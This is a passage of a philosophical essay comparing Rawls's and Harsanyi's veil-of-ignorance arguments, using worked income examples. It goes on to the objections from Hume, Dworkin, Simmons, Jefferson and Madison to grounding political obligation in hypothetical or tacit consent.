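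The parties' agreement also depends on how Rawls describes them. He says he wants to define the original position so as to get the desired solution. He starts from conditions that most people find reasonable, compares the resulting principles with firm judgements, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and revises either side until they fit, which he calls reflective equilibrium. Someone who does not share those judgements can object to the description itself. Some critics think it wrongly leaves out benevolence, for example, and others think people have rights before they have a society. The parties' unanimity does not answer such an objector, because he denies that they were the right people to ask.

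### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published his version in 1953, in two pages without symbols, and Mongin (2001) reconstructs it in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. Harsanyi asked when a preference about how society should be arranged is moral rather than merely selfish. His test is whether a person would hold it in complete ignorance of her own position, which he took to mean having an equal chance of obtaining each position in society.

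The economist William Vickrey suggested something similar in 1945, but his chooser keeps her own tastes and is ignorant only of her income. Harsanyi went further in a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which Mongin quotes. If Harsanyi's chooser might end up in a monk's position, she must judge that position by the monk's tastes. Mongin thinks this is an improvement, because someone who judges every life by her own tastes has hardly left her own point of view.

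The mathematics comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. If a person's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, it is possible to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, all added together. With *n* people in society and a chance of 1/*n* of being each of them, her expected utility is

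W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

where u₁ is the utility of the first person's position, judged by that person's tastes, and so on. This is average utility, so a rational and impartial chooser ranks societies by how well off people are on average. Harsanyi thought that this followed "without any additional ethical postulates", in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online essay. When the population is fixed, the average and the total rank societies alike. When it can grow, Rawls thinks the parties would prefer the average, because a high total is compatible with an enormous population living very badly.

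Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains an argument that uses no veil. It assumes that each person's preferences and the moral ranking of prospects all obey expected utility theory. It also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto. It follows that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Making the weights equal requires a further assumption of equality. The argument depends on Ex-Ante Pareto, which anyone who thinks that final results matter in their own right will resist.

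### Two rules and three positions

Suppose a society of three equally large groups must choose between two rules. Rule A gives the groups incomes of 100, 60 and 8, and rule B gives them 50, 40 and 30. Both rules secure the same liberties and opportunities, and a chooser thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the groups.

| Standard | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 56 | 40 | A |
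| Average utility, if utility is the square root of income | 6.86 | 6.29 | A |
| Average utility, if utility is the logarithm of income (base 10) | 1.56 | 1.59 | B |
| Lowest income | 8 | 30 | B |

Under rule A, the square roots are 10, 7.75 and 2.83, and their average is 6.86. Both utility functions give more weight to an extra unit of income when a person is poor than when she is rich, but the logarithm does so more strongly. This affects each gamble's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed income a person would value as highly as the gamble. With square-root utility, the certainty equivalent is about 47 for rule A and about 40 for rule B. With logarithmic utility, it is about 36 for rule A and about 39 for rule B. If the worst place under rule A paid 10 instead of 8, a chooser with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between the two rules.

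The last row applies the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. A maximin chooser would switch to rule A only if its worst position gave more than 30.

These choosers are equally ignorant of who they will be, and none favours herself. They still disagree, so the veil alone does not determine the rule. A theorist who wants a unanimous result has to add an assumption about risk, and a loser under rule A can ask why the theorist should pick an assumption that would have led her to accept 8.

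Rawls's parties do not know their own taste for gambling, because he tries to avoid relying on anyone's particular attitude to risk. He argues that his principles are rational for anybody whose aversion to uncertainty about fundamental interests is within the normal range. He also concedes that if the parties are as cautious as a normal person would be with so much at stake, a utilitarian who counts that caution in their utilities may arrive at nearly the same economic policy as he does. In that case he would choose his own principle because it is simpler. Lara Buchak's 2017 proposal, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, falls between Rawls's position and Harsanyi's. It gives extra weight to the worse off without looking only at the worst off. With weights of 60 per cent on the lowest income, 30 on the middle one and 10 on the highest, for instance, rule B would score 35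 and rule A 32.8.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Harsanyi's formula adds up different people's utilities. This makes sense only if there is a reason to put them on the same scale, and it is not obvious that there is one. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural unit. If the square root of income describes someone's choices among gambles, three times the square root describes them equally well. If Cleo holds the worst place under both rules and we triple all her utilities, the average becomes 8.74 for rule A and 9.94 for rule B. Rule B now has the higher average, although nobody's choices or incomes have changed.

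Harsanyi's chooser must therefore judge whether it is better to be Cleo, with Cleo's tastes, on 30 than to be somebody else, with his tastes, on 40. Mongin points out that choosers may make such judgements differently, and that unless we assume they all judge alike, each arrives at her own average. The same happens if they assign different probabilities to the positions. So without further assumptions, Harsanyi can show that each impartial person has some ranking of societies, but not that they all have the same one, as step 3 of the contract argument requires.

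The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether Harsanyi's result was utilitarian. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), his reasons were technical and concerned von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The example can illustrate this kind of worry. Suppose that people's satisfaction rises with the square root of income, but that they dislike risking their satisfaction and so choose among gambles as if their utility were logarithmic. Harsanyi's formula uses the numbers that fit their choices and selects rule B, while a classical utilitarian, who adds up satisfaction, selects rule A. Mongin and Pivato are more concerned that neither of Harsanyi's arguments carries over well to Leonard Savage's decision theory, the version economists usually treat as standard, in which people supply their own probabilities.

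Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people, but Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* on grounds of common sense and practical need. His common unit is the just perceivable increment of happiness, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. People often make rough comparisons, as when they give the last seat on a bus to the person who looks most tired. But Harsanyi needs comparisons precise enough to add up people's utilities, and a person who loses because of a small difference in the totals may reasonably doubt them.

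Rawls also objects that Harsanyi's chooser has no aims that she counts as her own. In ordinary decisions, a person assesses every outcome by her own aims, but Harsanyi's chooser assesses each position by the aims of whoever holds it. Rawls calls her a "bare person". His own parties have fundamental interests that they want to protect, although they do not know the details, and he compares positions by their shares of primary goods instead of by satisfaction. This makes the comparison easier but cruder, because two people with shares of 30 count as equally well off even if one of them is ill and needs most of it for medicine.

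### Equal chances or the worst case

Harsanyi's equal chance follows the principle of insufficient reason, under which someone with no evidence about which of several possibilities is true treats them as equally likely. Rawls gives Laplace's example of a person who draws a ball from one of two urns without knowing which, and who treats the two urns as equally likely. He argues that the parties in the original position know nothing about their society that supports equal probabilities, and that they need to justify their choice to descendants who will live with it. Different probabilities can change the choice. If the chance of landing in the worst group were a half instead of a third, with the rest split evenly, the chooser with square-root utility would prefer rule B, by 6.09 to 5.85.

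A defender of Harsanyi can say that the equal chance only expresses the idea that everybody counts equally and was never an estimate. That is a respectable moral view, but it changes the argument. Mongin distinguishes two kinds of impartiality, not knowing who one is and treating people equally. He observes that assuming the second at the start weakens an argument meant to derive utilitarianism from the first. He concludes that Harsanyi's reasoning cannot get fully from impartiality to utilitarianism, even with generous technical assumptions.

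Rawls proposes two principles in place of average utility. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, and nobody may trade these for economic gains once a society can secure them. Inequalities are acceptable only if there is fair equality of opportunity and they benefit the least advantaged, a condition he calls the difference principle. He supports the two principles by comparing them with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks maximin is not a sensible rule in general but becomes plausible when people cannot estimate probabilities, when they care little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options could have intolerable outcomes. He argues that the original position has all these features to a high degree.

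In the example, rule B is the cautious choice, and the case for it depends largely on whether people can live well on 30. If they can, a chance of 100 may not be worth the risk of 8. If 30 is barely enough to live on and 60 would transform a person's life, the gains above the minimum matter, and one of Rawls's conditions fails.

Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that the parties should maximise expected utility instead. Rawls had already discussed a case in which one option gives either nothing or 1,000, and the other gives either 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is better by a thousandth of a unit. Rawls argued that such choices do not arise in the design of real institutions, because equal liberties, open opportunities and competition prevent large gains for the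 rich from depending on tiny changes for the poor. This claim about how economies behave may be false of some of them.

Three years after the book, Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished the difference principle, a standard of fair distribution, from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty, and tried to defend the principle without the rule. In a preface dated 1990, he still thought the difference principle important but admitted that the case for it would probably never be as strong as the case for equal liberty and fair opportunity. Someone who rejects his view on incomes may therefore still accept that the parties would refuse to risk slavery, which is enough to answer the slaveholder.

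### The strains of commitment

Rawls has an argument against choices like rule A that does not depend on probabilities or any measure of utility. The parties are making an agreement, and to do so in good faith they must be able to honour it even if the worst happens to them. He calls the burden of honouring it the strains of commitment. Waldron writes in *The strains of commitment* (2015) that some readers see this point as key to the whole case for Rawls's principles.

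Rawls's own example is losing one's freedom for life so that others can enjoy a greater good. He doubts that anyone could promise to accept this, because keeping such a promise exceeds "the capacity of human nature". The same reasoning applies to the income example. Suppose that a person needs 20 to feed and house herself. Whoever draws 8 under rule A must go hungry while respecting the property of neighbours who have 100. The police might make her comply, but no party could honestly have promised to comply willingly. The parties therefore cannot choose rule A, even if they all have square-root utility and think it the better gamble.

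This excludes some rules without selecting one. Suppose rule C gives incomes of 90, 50 and 25. Everybody can live under it, and its average utility is higher than rule B's with either function (7.19 to 6.29 for the square root and 1.68 to 1.59 for the logarithm). Maximin still selects rule B, because its lowest income is 30 and rule C's is 25. The strains of commitment give no reason to prefer either rule, so they support a guaranteed minimum better than they support the difference principle.

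The constraint also changes what people can say to a loser such as Marta, whose injury cost her $50,000 under the fault rule. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of society, not accident law, but her case is similar in structure. If each of the 100,000 adults paid $50 a year into a fund, it could compensate all 100 injured pedestrians in full. Apart from its running costs, the fund would cost as much on average as the fault rule, and it would ruin nobody. A voter who asked whether she could live with the worst outcome would choose the fund. If the voters chose the fault rule anyway and the loss left Marta destitute, she could say that they had asked her for a promise she could hardly have made in good faith, when a cheap alternative existed. She could not say this if she were rich enough to absorb the loss. Accepting a fair procedure would then bind people only to results they could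 honestly have agreed to live with.

Rawls limits the constraint in two ways. He says that if every available principle carried similar risks, the parties would have to disregard the problem. A society so poor that every rule leaves somebody below 20 could not use the constraint to reject every rule. He also grants that people who profit from clearly unjust institutions may find reform very hard to bear, but he thinks they could not have kept their position anyway. A landowner who loses his estate in a just reform cannot avoid the loss because he finds it hard to accept.

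It is less clear how to measure the strain. Poor people have often put up with very unequal arrangements peacefully because of religion, habit or fear. If willing compliance were the only test, a society that trained its poor to be submissive would pass. Rawls has an answer, because he requires that everyone know the principles and the reasons for them. Under average utility, the less fortunate must accept other people's greater gains as a sufficient reason for their own lower prospects throughout life. He thinks this tends to damage their self-respect, though how often it does is a question for psychology.

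A utilitarian may say that resentment and broken agreements are harms like any others, so a proper estimate of the utility of having 8 already includes them. Rawls would not accept this, because a party who foresees that she could not keep her word has a reason not to give it, however much the others would gain from the arrangement.

### How this differs from Buchanan's agreement

Lemieux notes that Buchanan later called Rawls's setting "closely related to" the one in *The Calculus of Consent*. *The constitution as a utilitarian contract*, a chapter of *Public Choice III*, likewise treats the theories of Rawls, Harsanyi, and Buchanan and Tullock as using uncertainty about future positions for similar purposes. But the theories differ on whether that uncertainty arises naturally in society.

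Edgeworth argued that self-interested people would accept the principle of utility for political decisions because, over many decisions, it would probably serve each of them best. Buchanan and Tullock reason similarly that a voter will sometimes win and sometimes lose. Rawls replies that Edgeworth's argument works only if the decisions are numerous, small and largely independent, and if people move between social positions more or less at random. His counterexample is a country that removes its tariffs on imported food so that industrial workers can eat more cheaply. The change may raise total welfare but leave the landowning class permanently worse off. Buchanan and Tullock set aside societies with such fixed divisions. Rawls thinks that lasting differences of birth and talent are the normal condition of any society, so he has people choose principles without knowing their own birth or talents.

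The choosers also differ. Buchanan's are actual people who know their religion, wealth and talents, and any of them may refuse to agree. Harsanyi needs no contract because he describes how one person forms a moral judgement. She may know every fact about her society except which person she is. Rawls objects to allowing her that much knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he worries that people's existing desires may themselves come from unjust institutions. In a segregated society, an impartial average of people's satisfaction would include the satisfaction that racists take in segregation.

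Rawls's parties agree unanimously because of how he describes them, and their agreement shows what follows from fair conditions of choice. Marta's vote for the fault rule adds nothing to the case that the rule is just. A neighbour who voted against it and a child born later have the same reasons as she does to accept just principles. They can challenge the conditions or the reasoning, but their refusal alone does not count against the principles. For Rawls, a real agreement also proves little if people knew their positions when they bargained. He denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice, which rules out Buchanan's renegotiation test, because that test makes a person's claim depend on what he could expect to get if the talks failed.

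## The objection that nobody consented

Rawls can dismiss a refusal because his principles never depended on anyone's actual agreement. Critics reply that he has given up the most persuasive part of the contract argument. Marta's neighbours can hold her to the fault rule by pointing to her vote, but hardly anybody has voted on the basic rules of the country they live in. If real agreement is rare and imagined agreement binds nobody, the argument justifies very little of the power that governments use.

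### Hume's sleeping passenger

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume called consent the best foundation for government but objected that it has almost never existed. Nearly every government on record, he argued, began in conquest or usurpation. He argued that even the Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, lacked general consent. It changed only the succession to the throne, and a majority of seven hundred people made the change for nearly ten million. Most of the others may have been content, but the new government punished anyone who refused to submit. Even in democratic Athens, he estimated, less than a tenth of the people bound by the laws, including women, slaves and foreigners, ever voted on them.

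Some defenders of the contract placed it in the distant past. Hume granted that the earliest societies may have begun by agreement, since no single man was strong enough to force a multitude. But he objected that governments have changed many times since, and that this defence assumes parents can bind their descendants for ever. Other defenders said that people consent by staying where they are. Hume answered that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wages cannot simply leave. He compared this to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on the ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

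Hume added that people can consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people think they owe allegiance by birth. The clearest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws, a case Brennan and Buchanan also use. Yet he noticed that governments rely less on the foreigner's loyalty than on a native's. If consent were the real source of allegiance, we would expect them to rely on the foreigner's more.

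Hume also had an argument that would apply even if everyone had promised to obey. He argued that people should keep promises because society could not survive if they did not, and that they should obey magistrates for the same reason, so there is no need to base obedience on a promise. This is an objection to Brennan and Buchanan, who explain the duty to follow rules as a duty to keep one's word. But Hume's reason is too general to settle which rule Marta must put up with, as her vote does, because society could survive under either the fault rule or the strict rule. Hume saw a similar difficulty about rulers. He thought the general duty to obey was strong but that it was often doubtful whom to obey. He gave great weight to long possession of power, which does not help people who are choosing a new rule.

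### Silence and force

In *Forms and conditions*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1998) lists requirements that consent must meet to be binding. It must be voluntary, so agreement obtained by coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage does not count. Its content must also be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce a contract to become a slave. These requirements are stricter than Brennan and Buchanan's. In Buchanan's story of two people who agree to stop stealing from each other, B accepts 7 units to A's 15 because he is weaker, so by Simmons's standard it is doubtful whether the agreement binds him.

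Simmons accepts that silence can count as consent. In *Consent and Voting*, Ward retells Simmons's example of a chairperson who asks whether anyone objects to moving next week's meeting to another day. Those who say nothing have agreed, because the chair asked and they had an acceptable way to object. Most citizens are never in this position, because no official asks them when they reach adulthood whether they object to the constitution, and objecting would not release them from its laws. Simmons concludes that few people have consented to the states that govern them. He also holds that showing people are better off with a state does not settle whether it has a right to rule a particular person.

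The economist Randall Holcombe, who writes in the same field as Buchanan, is harsher. He charges that constitutional contract theory renames coercion as agreement. He imagines a strong person and a weak one living without law. If the strong one takes everything, the weak one has no reason to produce anything, so the strong one offers to take only 30 per cent. Holcombe thinks governments and taxpayers have roughly this relationship, except that the ruler also protects taxpayers to guard his source of income. Both sides do better than before, but one set the terms by threatening the other, as a highwayman does when he offers a choice between your money and your life.

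Holcombe uses the same story to compare Rawls's theory with Buchanan's. Behind Rawls's veil, neither person would agree to pay 30 per cent to whoever turned out to be stronger. In Buchanan's renegotiation, where people keep their natural advantages, they might well agree. The theorists therefore disagree even about a case with only two people, yet both could tell a protesting taxpayer that he had agreed "conceptually". Holcombe says nobody can refute such a claim, because there is no evidence about an agreement that never took place. He regards the theory as propaganda that makes taxes cheaper to collect.

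This is a strong case against anyone who describes existing states as the product of agreement, but a weaker one against the idea that people could agree to coercion. Holcombe says that if people agreed to pay their taxes, nobody would need to force them. But a villager may be willing to pay for a flood barrier only if she knows that the others will pay too, and may vote for compulsion for that reason. Holcombe answers that in any large group a few people would still object, on principle or out of selfishness. He is probably right that agreement would not be unanimous, but the villagers who voted for compulsion have still agreed to it. The theory may suit rulers and still be true. The charge that no evidence could count against it does not fit *The Calculus of Consent*, where a vote against a proposal is evidence that it harms somebody, though governments seldom hold the vote.

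### The painting

A defender can accept everything Hume and Holcombe say about history and still claim that people would have agreed. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), challenges this claim with an example. On Monday a man owns a painting whose value he does not know, and he would accept $100 for it if asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. On Wednesday a buyer asks a court to make him sell it for $100, because he would have agreed on Monday. The court should refuse. The man was lucky that nobody made him an offer on Monday, but that does not give the buyer a right to the painting.

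Dworkin objects to the move from step 3 to step 4 of the four-step argument. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that people in the original position would choose Rawls's principles. But step 4 says that whoever *accepted* a fair procedure has no complaint. If step 3 establishes only that people *would have* accepted it, the argument also needs the premise that a person who would have accepted a rule is bound as though she had. The painting is a counterexample to that premise.

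Dworkin's objection does not apply to real agreements. He says that a contract made in advance is a powerful argument in itself for enforcing its terms, even against someone who miscalculated her interests when she signed. If the owner had sold the painting on Monday, he could not have objected on Wednesday. Marta voted, so she is like an owner who sold. If she had been abroad on polling day, she would be like the owner whom nobody asked.

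Claims about what someone would have agreed to can still make sense. Dworkin describes a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first replies that the other would have agreed to this beforehand. He means that the proposal is so fair that only someone with money at stake could reject it. If the winning player can show that the proposal is unfair, he has no promise left to answer for, because he never made one.

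One defence of Rawls is that the veil of ignorance only stops people from bargaining for unfair advantages, so what the parties choose is also in everyone's interest today, leaving aside knowledge that nobody should use. Dworkin replies with a dilemma, which the earlier example of two rules for three groups can illustrate. A talented person who expects to be in the top group prefers rule A, which would give her 100, to rule B, which would give her 50. If rule A is obviously unfair, that is reason enough to reject it without a veil. If it is not obviously unfair, the veil has changed what is in her interest as well as screening out unfair proposals, and a choice that was prudent when she knew nothing about herself may not be prudent now. Dworkin ends up treating the original position as a product of Rawls's deeper theory and not as its foundation.

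Brennan and Buchanan agree with Dworkin that a promise nobody made cannot bind, but Buchanan often infers agreement where there has been no vote. An economist might argue that citizens uncertain of their future would all have chosen a particular tax rule, so those who now lose by it have no complaint. That economist is like the buyer in Dworkin's example, who demands a painting on Wednesday at the price its owner would have accepted on Monday, before learning its value. The "conceptual" unanimity that Lemieux defends has the same weakness.

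Buchanan's renegotiation test avoids part of the problem, because it asks what people would accept now, with the knowledge they have now. But in Dworkin's second version of the poker game, the player would have accepted the other's rule in advance only because he badly wanted to play. Dworkin says that such a player can admit this and add that he is lucky the other did not insist. B, who would settle for 7 because A could take more by fighting, can say the same. He would agree because he is weak, which does not suggest that the terms are fair.

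### What imagined agreement can still show

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, concedes much to Dworkin. If she promises someone $25 to weed her garden, he may enforce the agreement, but not if he weeds it unasked and then says she would have agreed to pay. She concludes that only actual consent licenses coercion. But she thinks critics have misunderstood how theorists like Rawls use hypothetical consent. In her view, they use it to justify principles by showing that people have reason to adopt them. A separate argument has to show that citizens must obey those principles and that the state may force them to.

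She also denies that imagined agreement merely illustrates principles we already know to be just. On her reading of Rawls, the principles are just because suitably placed people would choose them. When members of a society disagree about religion and morality, a theorist needs a test that does not assume one side's views, and the choices of idealised people are meant to provide one.

Stark calls a principle legitimate when it is justified in this way, but she does not mean that others may enforce it. She justifies enforcement on other grounds. Rawls holds that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, whether or not they promised to. But he defends this duty by saying that the parties in the original position would choose it, so the duty also rests on imagined agreement. Stark thinks this is harmless, because nobody expects moral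 duties to depend on consent. A sceptic may agree that the duty not to injure people does not depend on consent, and still doubt that a duty to obey the state is the same sort of duty.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends imagined agreement in a different way. An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would consent if she were awake. Her imagined consent seems to add nothing, because her reasons for consenting, such as wanting to live, already justify the transfusion. Enoch responds by comparing her with an unconscious Christian Scientist who would refuse. Survival would be equally good for both, yet there seems to be some moral difference between treating one and treating the other. It matters to the doctor that the first patient would agree, but not whether she would do so out of fear of death or because she wants to finish a philosophy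 paper.

According to Enoch, consent protects two things. One is non-alienation, a person's ability to live by her own deepest commitments. The other is sovereignty, her right to have the last word on certain matters. If he asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, she does not threaten his deepest commitments, but she overrides a decision that is his to make. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation, but it cannot protect sovereignty, because what he would have decided in other conditions is irrelevant once he has decided.

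Enoch is not writing about politics, and he warns that it may be dangerous to let a state judge which of its citizens' commitments run deep. His distinction still applies differently to the two veils. Imagined consent respects the patient because the imagined situation brings out what she cares about most. Rawls's veil hides what people care about most, so the Christian Scientist cannot recognise herself in a choice made without knowledge of her faith. Buchanan's choosers know their own convictions, so an accurate prediction of what they would accept may be relevant to respecting them. Enoch also thinks the case for imagined consent is weaker when the condition is "if he had been rational", as defenders of the state often put it, because the question is then about the reasons for agreeing instead of the person's own will.

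### Benefits, duties and reliable procedures

Other replies don't rely on consent. Under the principle of fair play, people who take the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe a share of its burdens. Rawls used this principle before he turned to a natural duty of justice. Stark's garden example is a problem for it, since the owner benefits from the weeding but owes nothing, presumably because she had no chance to decline. Defenders can reply that weeding is optional, while everyone needs protection from violence. This reply is more convincing for the basic functions of government than for the rest of what governments do.

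David Estlund, a theorist of democracy, proposes that a person who has a duty to consent to an arrangement is bound by it even if she refuses. *Against Normative Consent* (2016), which opposes the proposal, illustrates it with someone who needs another person's car to get quick medical attention. The owner may be morally required to agree, but if so, the emergency itself seems to justify taking the car, and the consent she ought to have given appears to add little.

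Randy Barnett, a legal scholar who contributed to the Liberty Fund exchange, thinks a constitution can do without unanimous consent if its procedures adequately ensure just laws. Such procedures sometimes fail, and an unjust law they produce is still binding in conscience until somebody establishes its injustice. The Liberty Fund essay raises the problem of how to establish it. If only an official body such as the Supreme Court can, a person must obey a law that she sincerely and correctly thinks unjust. If each person can decide for herself, everyone again has something like the veto that Barnett wanted to avoid.

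### The voter and the refuser

If Marta's vote was valid, her neighbours do not need any of these replies. She made an actual decision, which Dworkin accepts counts against her, and Enoch's concern for sovereignty supports them. But if her employer had threatened to dismiss anyone who voted for the strict rule, her vote would not bind her under Simmons's conditions. Stark's argument might then show that the fault rule is a good one, without giving the neighbours permission to enforce it. They could appeal to fair play if Marta herself had hit a pedestrian the year before, while driving carefully, and had paid nothing. Barnett would require them to show that the courts applying the rule protect people's rights reliably. Even if her vote was valid, she might still be free to complain about the size of the loss, which is a separate dispute.

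The resident whose eyesight bars him from driving gains nothing from the fault rule and voted against it. His voting counts as agreeing to accept the result only if he had accepted the rule for counting votes, and he may have voted because it was the only way to protect himself. Behind Harsanyi's veil he would have chosen the fault rule, since it costs the average person $10 less. Stark could say that this hypothetical choice gives him a reason to accept the rule. Enoch's account of the salt suggests that the choice gives nobody the right to override his refusal, at least if the matter is his to decide.

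But unlike the salt, an accident rule is not his alone to decide. The town cannot apply a different rule to each pedestrian, and if his refusal settled the question, he would be deciding for 100,000 people. His refusal shows that the others lack his consent, not that he should have had his way, so they need another reason to hold him to the rule. Fair play is a weak argument here because he can ask what he gains from this particular rule. Provided that the courts would hear a claim that the rule is unjust to people who cannot drive, Barnett's argument fits better, because it does not depend on what he gains or how he voted.

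### The dead, the living and the unborn

No one born after the rules were made was asked to consent to them. In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that it does not. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not burden it for those who come later. For example, if the last two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took up the whole rent of French land, he thought the living French would not have had to give their country to the lenders.

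To turn this into a rule, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all come of age on one day and die on another. Hume had imagined the same thing, using silkworms and butterflies as examples, and concluded that because real generations overlap, the young must largely conform to the constitution they find. Jefferson drew a different conclusion from the overlap. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years, after which most of those who had made a decision would have died. He wrote that every constitution and law naturally expires at that point, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force and not of right".

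Limiting how long a constitution lasts does not remove the problem. In Jefferson's model society of 348,417 adults, 10,675 people turn 21 each year. Those who come of age in the first year after a constitution is adopted would live under it for about 18 years before they could vote on a new one. Since the number of adults stays constant, by the end of the term about half of all adults would never have had a vote on it.

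In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that majority rule faces the same difficulty. He argued that a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement to let majorities decide, not from natural law, and that everyone must have joined that agreement. If people cannot join tacitly, a majority cannot bind those who grow up in the society unless each new adult expressly assents or the whole society passes every law again unanimously. Jefferson's majorities would then have no more authority over a 21-year-old than the dead do. Madison concluded that we should infer assent wherever no positive dissent appears.

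Madison protects majority rule by inferring assent from silence, but the inference has two weaknesses. Simmons's chairperson could make it because she had asked a question, whereas Madison makes it when nobody has asked. It also covers only people who stay silent, so it does not apply to someone who gives positive dissent by openly rejecting the constitution.

Madison's second argument does not rely on consent. The living have a claim only to the earth in its natural state, and those who enjoy the improvements made by the dead owe something for them. A debt incurred to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born, and they may fairly help to pay it, as long as the burdens they inherit do not exceed the benefits. In a recent Federalist Society video, *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman extends this argument to the Constitution, as an improvement that puts the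 living in debt. Madison's letter applied it to debts and other commitments that a legislature cannot revoke, and his objections about constitutions were mainly practical. The extension is not straightforward, because people can tell when they have paid a debt, but it is much harder to say when they have obeyed an inherited constitution for long enough.

The other replies also apply to the unborn to some extent. If a principle is justified to everybody, as Stark thinks some are, it is justified to people born later, who have the same reasons to accept it as their parents. Enoch's unconscious patient, like the unborn, cannot answer, but the doctor can find out what the patient cares about, and nobody can do that for a person who will be born in eighty years. Each generation can apply Barnett's test again by checking whether the procedures still protect its rights.

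Jefferson wanted laws to expire after a fixed time, and he foresaw the objection that a power to repeal old laws leaves the living just as free. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct every proposal, so it is easier to let a law lapse than to repeal one. A time limit requires a law's supporters, rather than its objectors, to assemble a majority. Madison agreed that the obstacles were real but thought they made time limits dangerous. He warned that if supporters failed to renew the laws in time, most property rights would vanish and the country might be left without a government. He also expected the approach of each deadline to lower the value of property and discourage steady work.

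## Whether a loser can complain about a gamble that was fair beforehand

Suppose all the adults in Marta's country voted freely for the fault rule, nobody knew more than anybody else, and a careful driver later happened to hit her. Then the only dispute is over step 4, the claim that someone who accepted a fair procedure has no complaint against its result.

Ten people must choose between two rules. Rule R picks one of them by lot, leaves that person at 0 and gives the other nine 100 each. Rule S gives all ten 80. The numbers measure wellbeing rather than money, because cautious people may reasonably refuse a money gamble even when its average payoff is higher. They are on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, which already allows for how much people dislike risk, so each of the ten regards the gamble in R as exactly as good as a guaranteed 90 and has no reason to prefer S out of caution.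 All ten vote for R, knowing that one of them will certainly end up 80 worse off than under S so that the other nine can be 20 better off, and Nadia is then picked by lot.

### Better for each, so better overall

This vote relies on the ex ante Pareto principle that an option is better overall if it is better for each person's prospects. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem depends on the same principle.

The principle is attractive because imposing S on the ten would overrule all of them for the sake of a person who, at the time, also wanted R. It also avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss, because each person weighs only her own chances. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject the principle in cases like this one but state the best defence of it. Whoever chose R could tell Nadia that they had weighed her chance of a gain against her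 risk of a loss as her own guardian would have, and had done the best they could for her with the information they had.

This defence relies on the preferences people had before the draw. Mongin and Pivato explain that respecting unanimous preferences can mean respecting those people hold before the uncertainty ends or those they hold after it. After the draw, nine people prefer R and Nadia prefers S, so their preferences are no longer unanimous.

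### Diamond's coin and the fairness of lotteries

Harsanyi's formula favours R because its total is 900 and S's is 800. But the total would still be 900 if the rule assigned the 0 to Nadia by name. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of difficulty in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates his example as a choice between one policy for certain and a coin toss between that policy and another. If the first policy gives a prize to Ann and the second gives it to Ben, a utilitarian who weights them equally is indifferent between giving Ann the prize and tossing the coin, since either way one person gets it. Diamond thought the toss was fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

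Harsanyi's theorem excludes this preference because it requires moral judgements to obey the independence axiom. Under that axiom, anyone who is indifferent between Ann's winning and Ben's winning must also be indifferent between either result and a toss. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes Harsanyi's 1975 reply that people who act on behalf of others must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Sen answered that he did not believe a higher standard meant the independence axiom. The 2023 paper adds that another of Harsanyi's assumptions forbids society to be more averse to risk than its members. A planner would break that assumption if she chose S for the ten because she thought she should be more careful with their lives than they would be.

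Diamond's objection also matters for step 4. Anyone who tells Nadia that she had the same chance as everybody else is treating the chance as something of value to her, and Harsanyi's total gives it no value. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, following David Wasserman, describe two accounts of why a lottery is fair. On the prophylactic view, it is fair only because it prevents favouritism. This shows Nadia that nobody picked on her, but it does not answer a complaint about how much she lost. On the distributive view, an equal chance of a good is an equal share of something with expected value. Once Nadia has lost, the chance adds nothing to her wellbeing, but having had it makes the unequal result less unfair.

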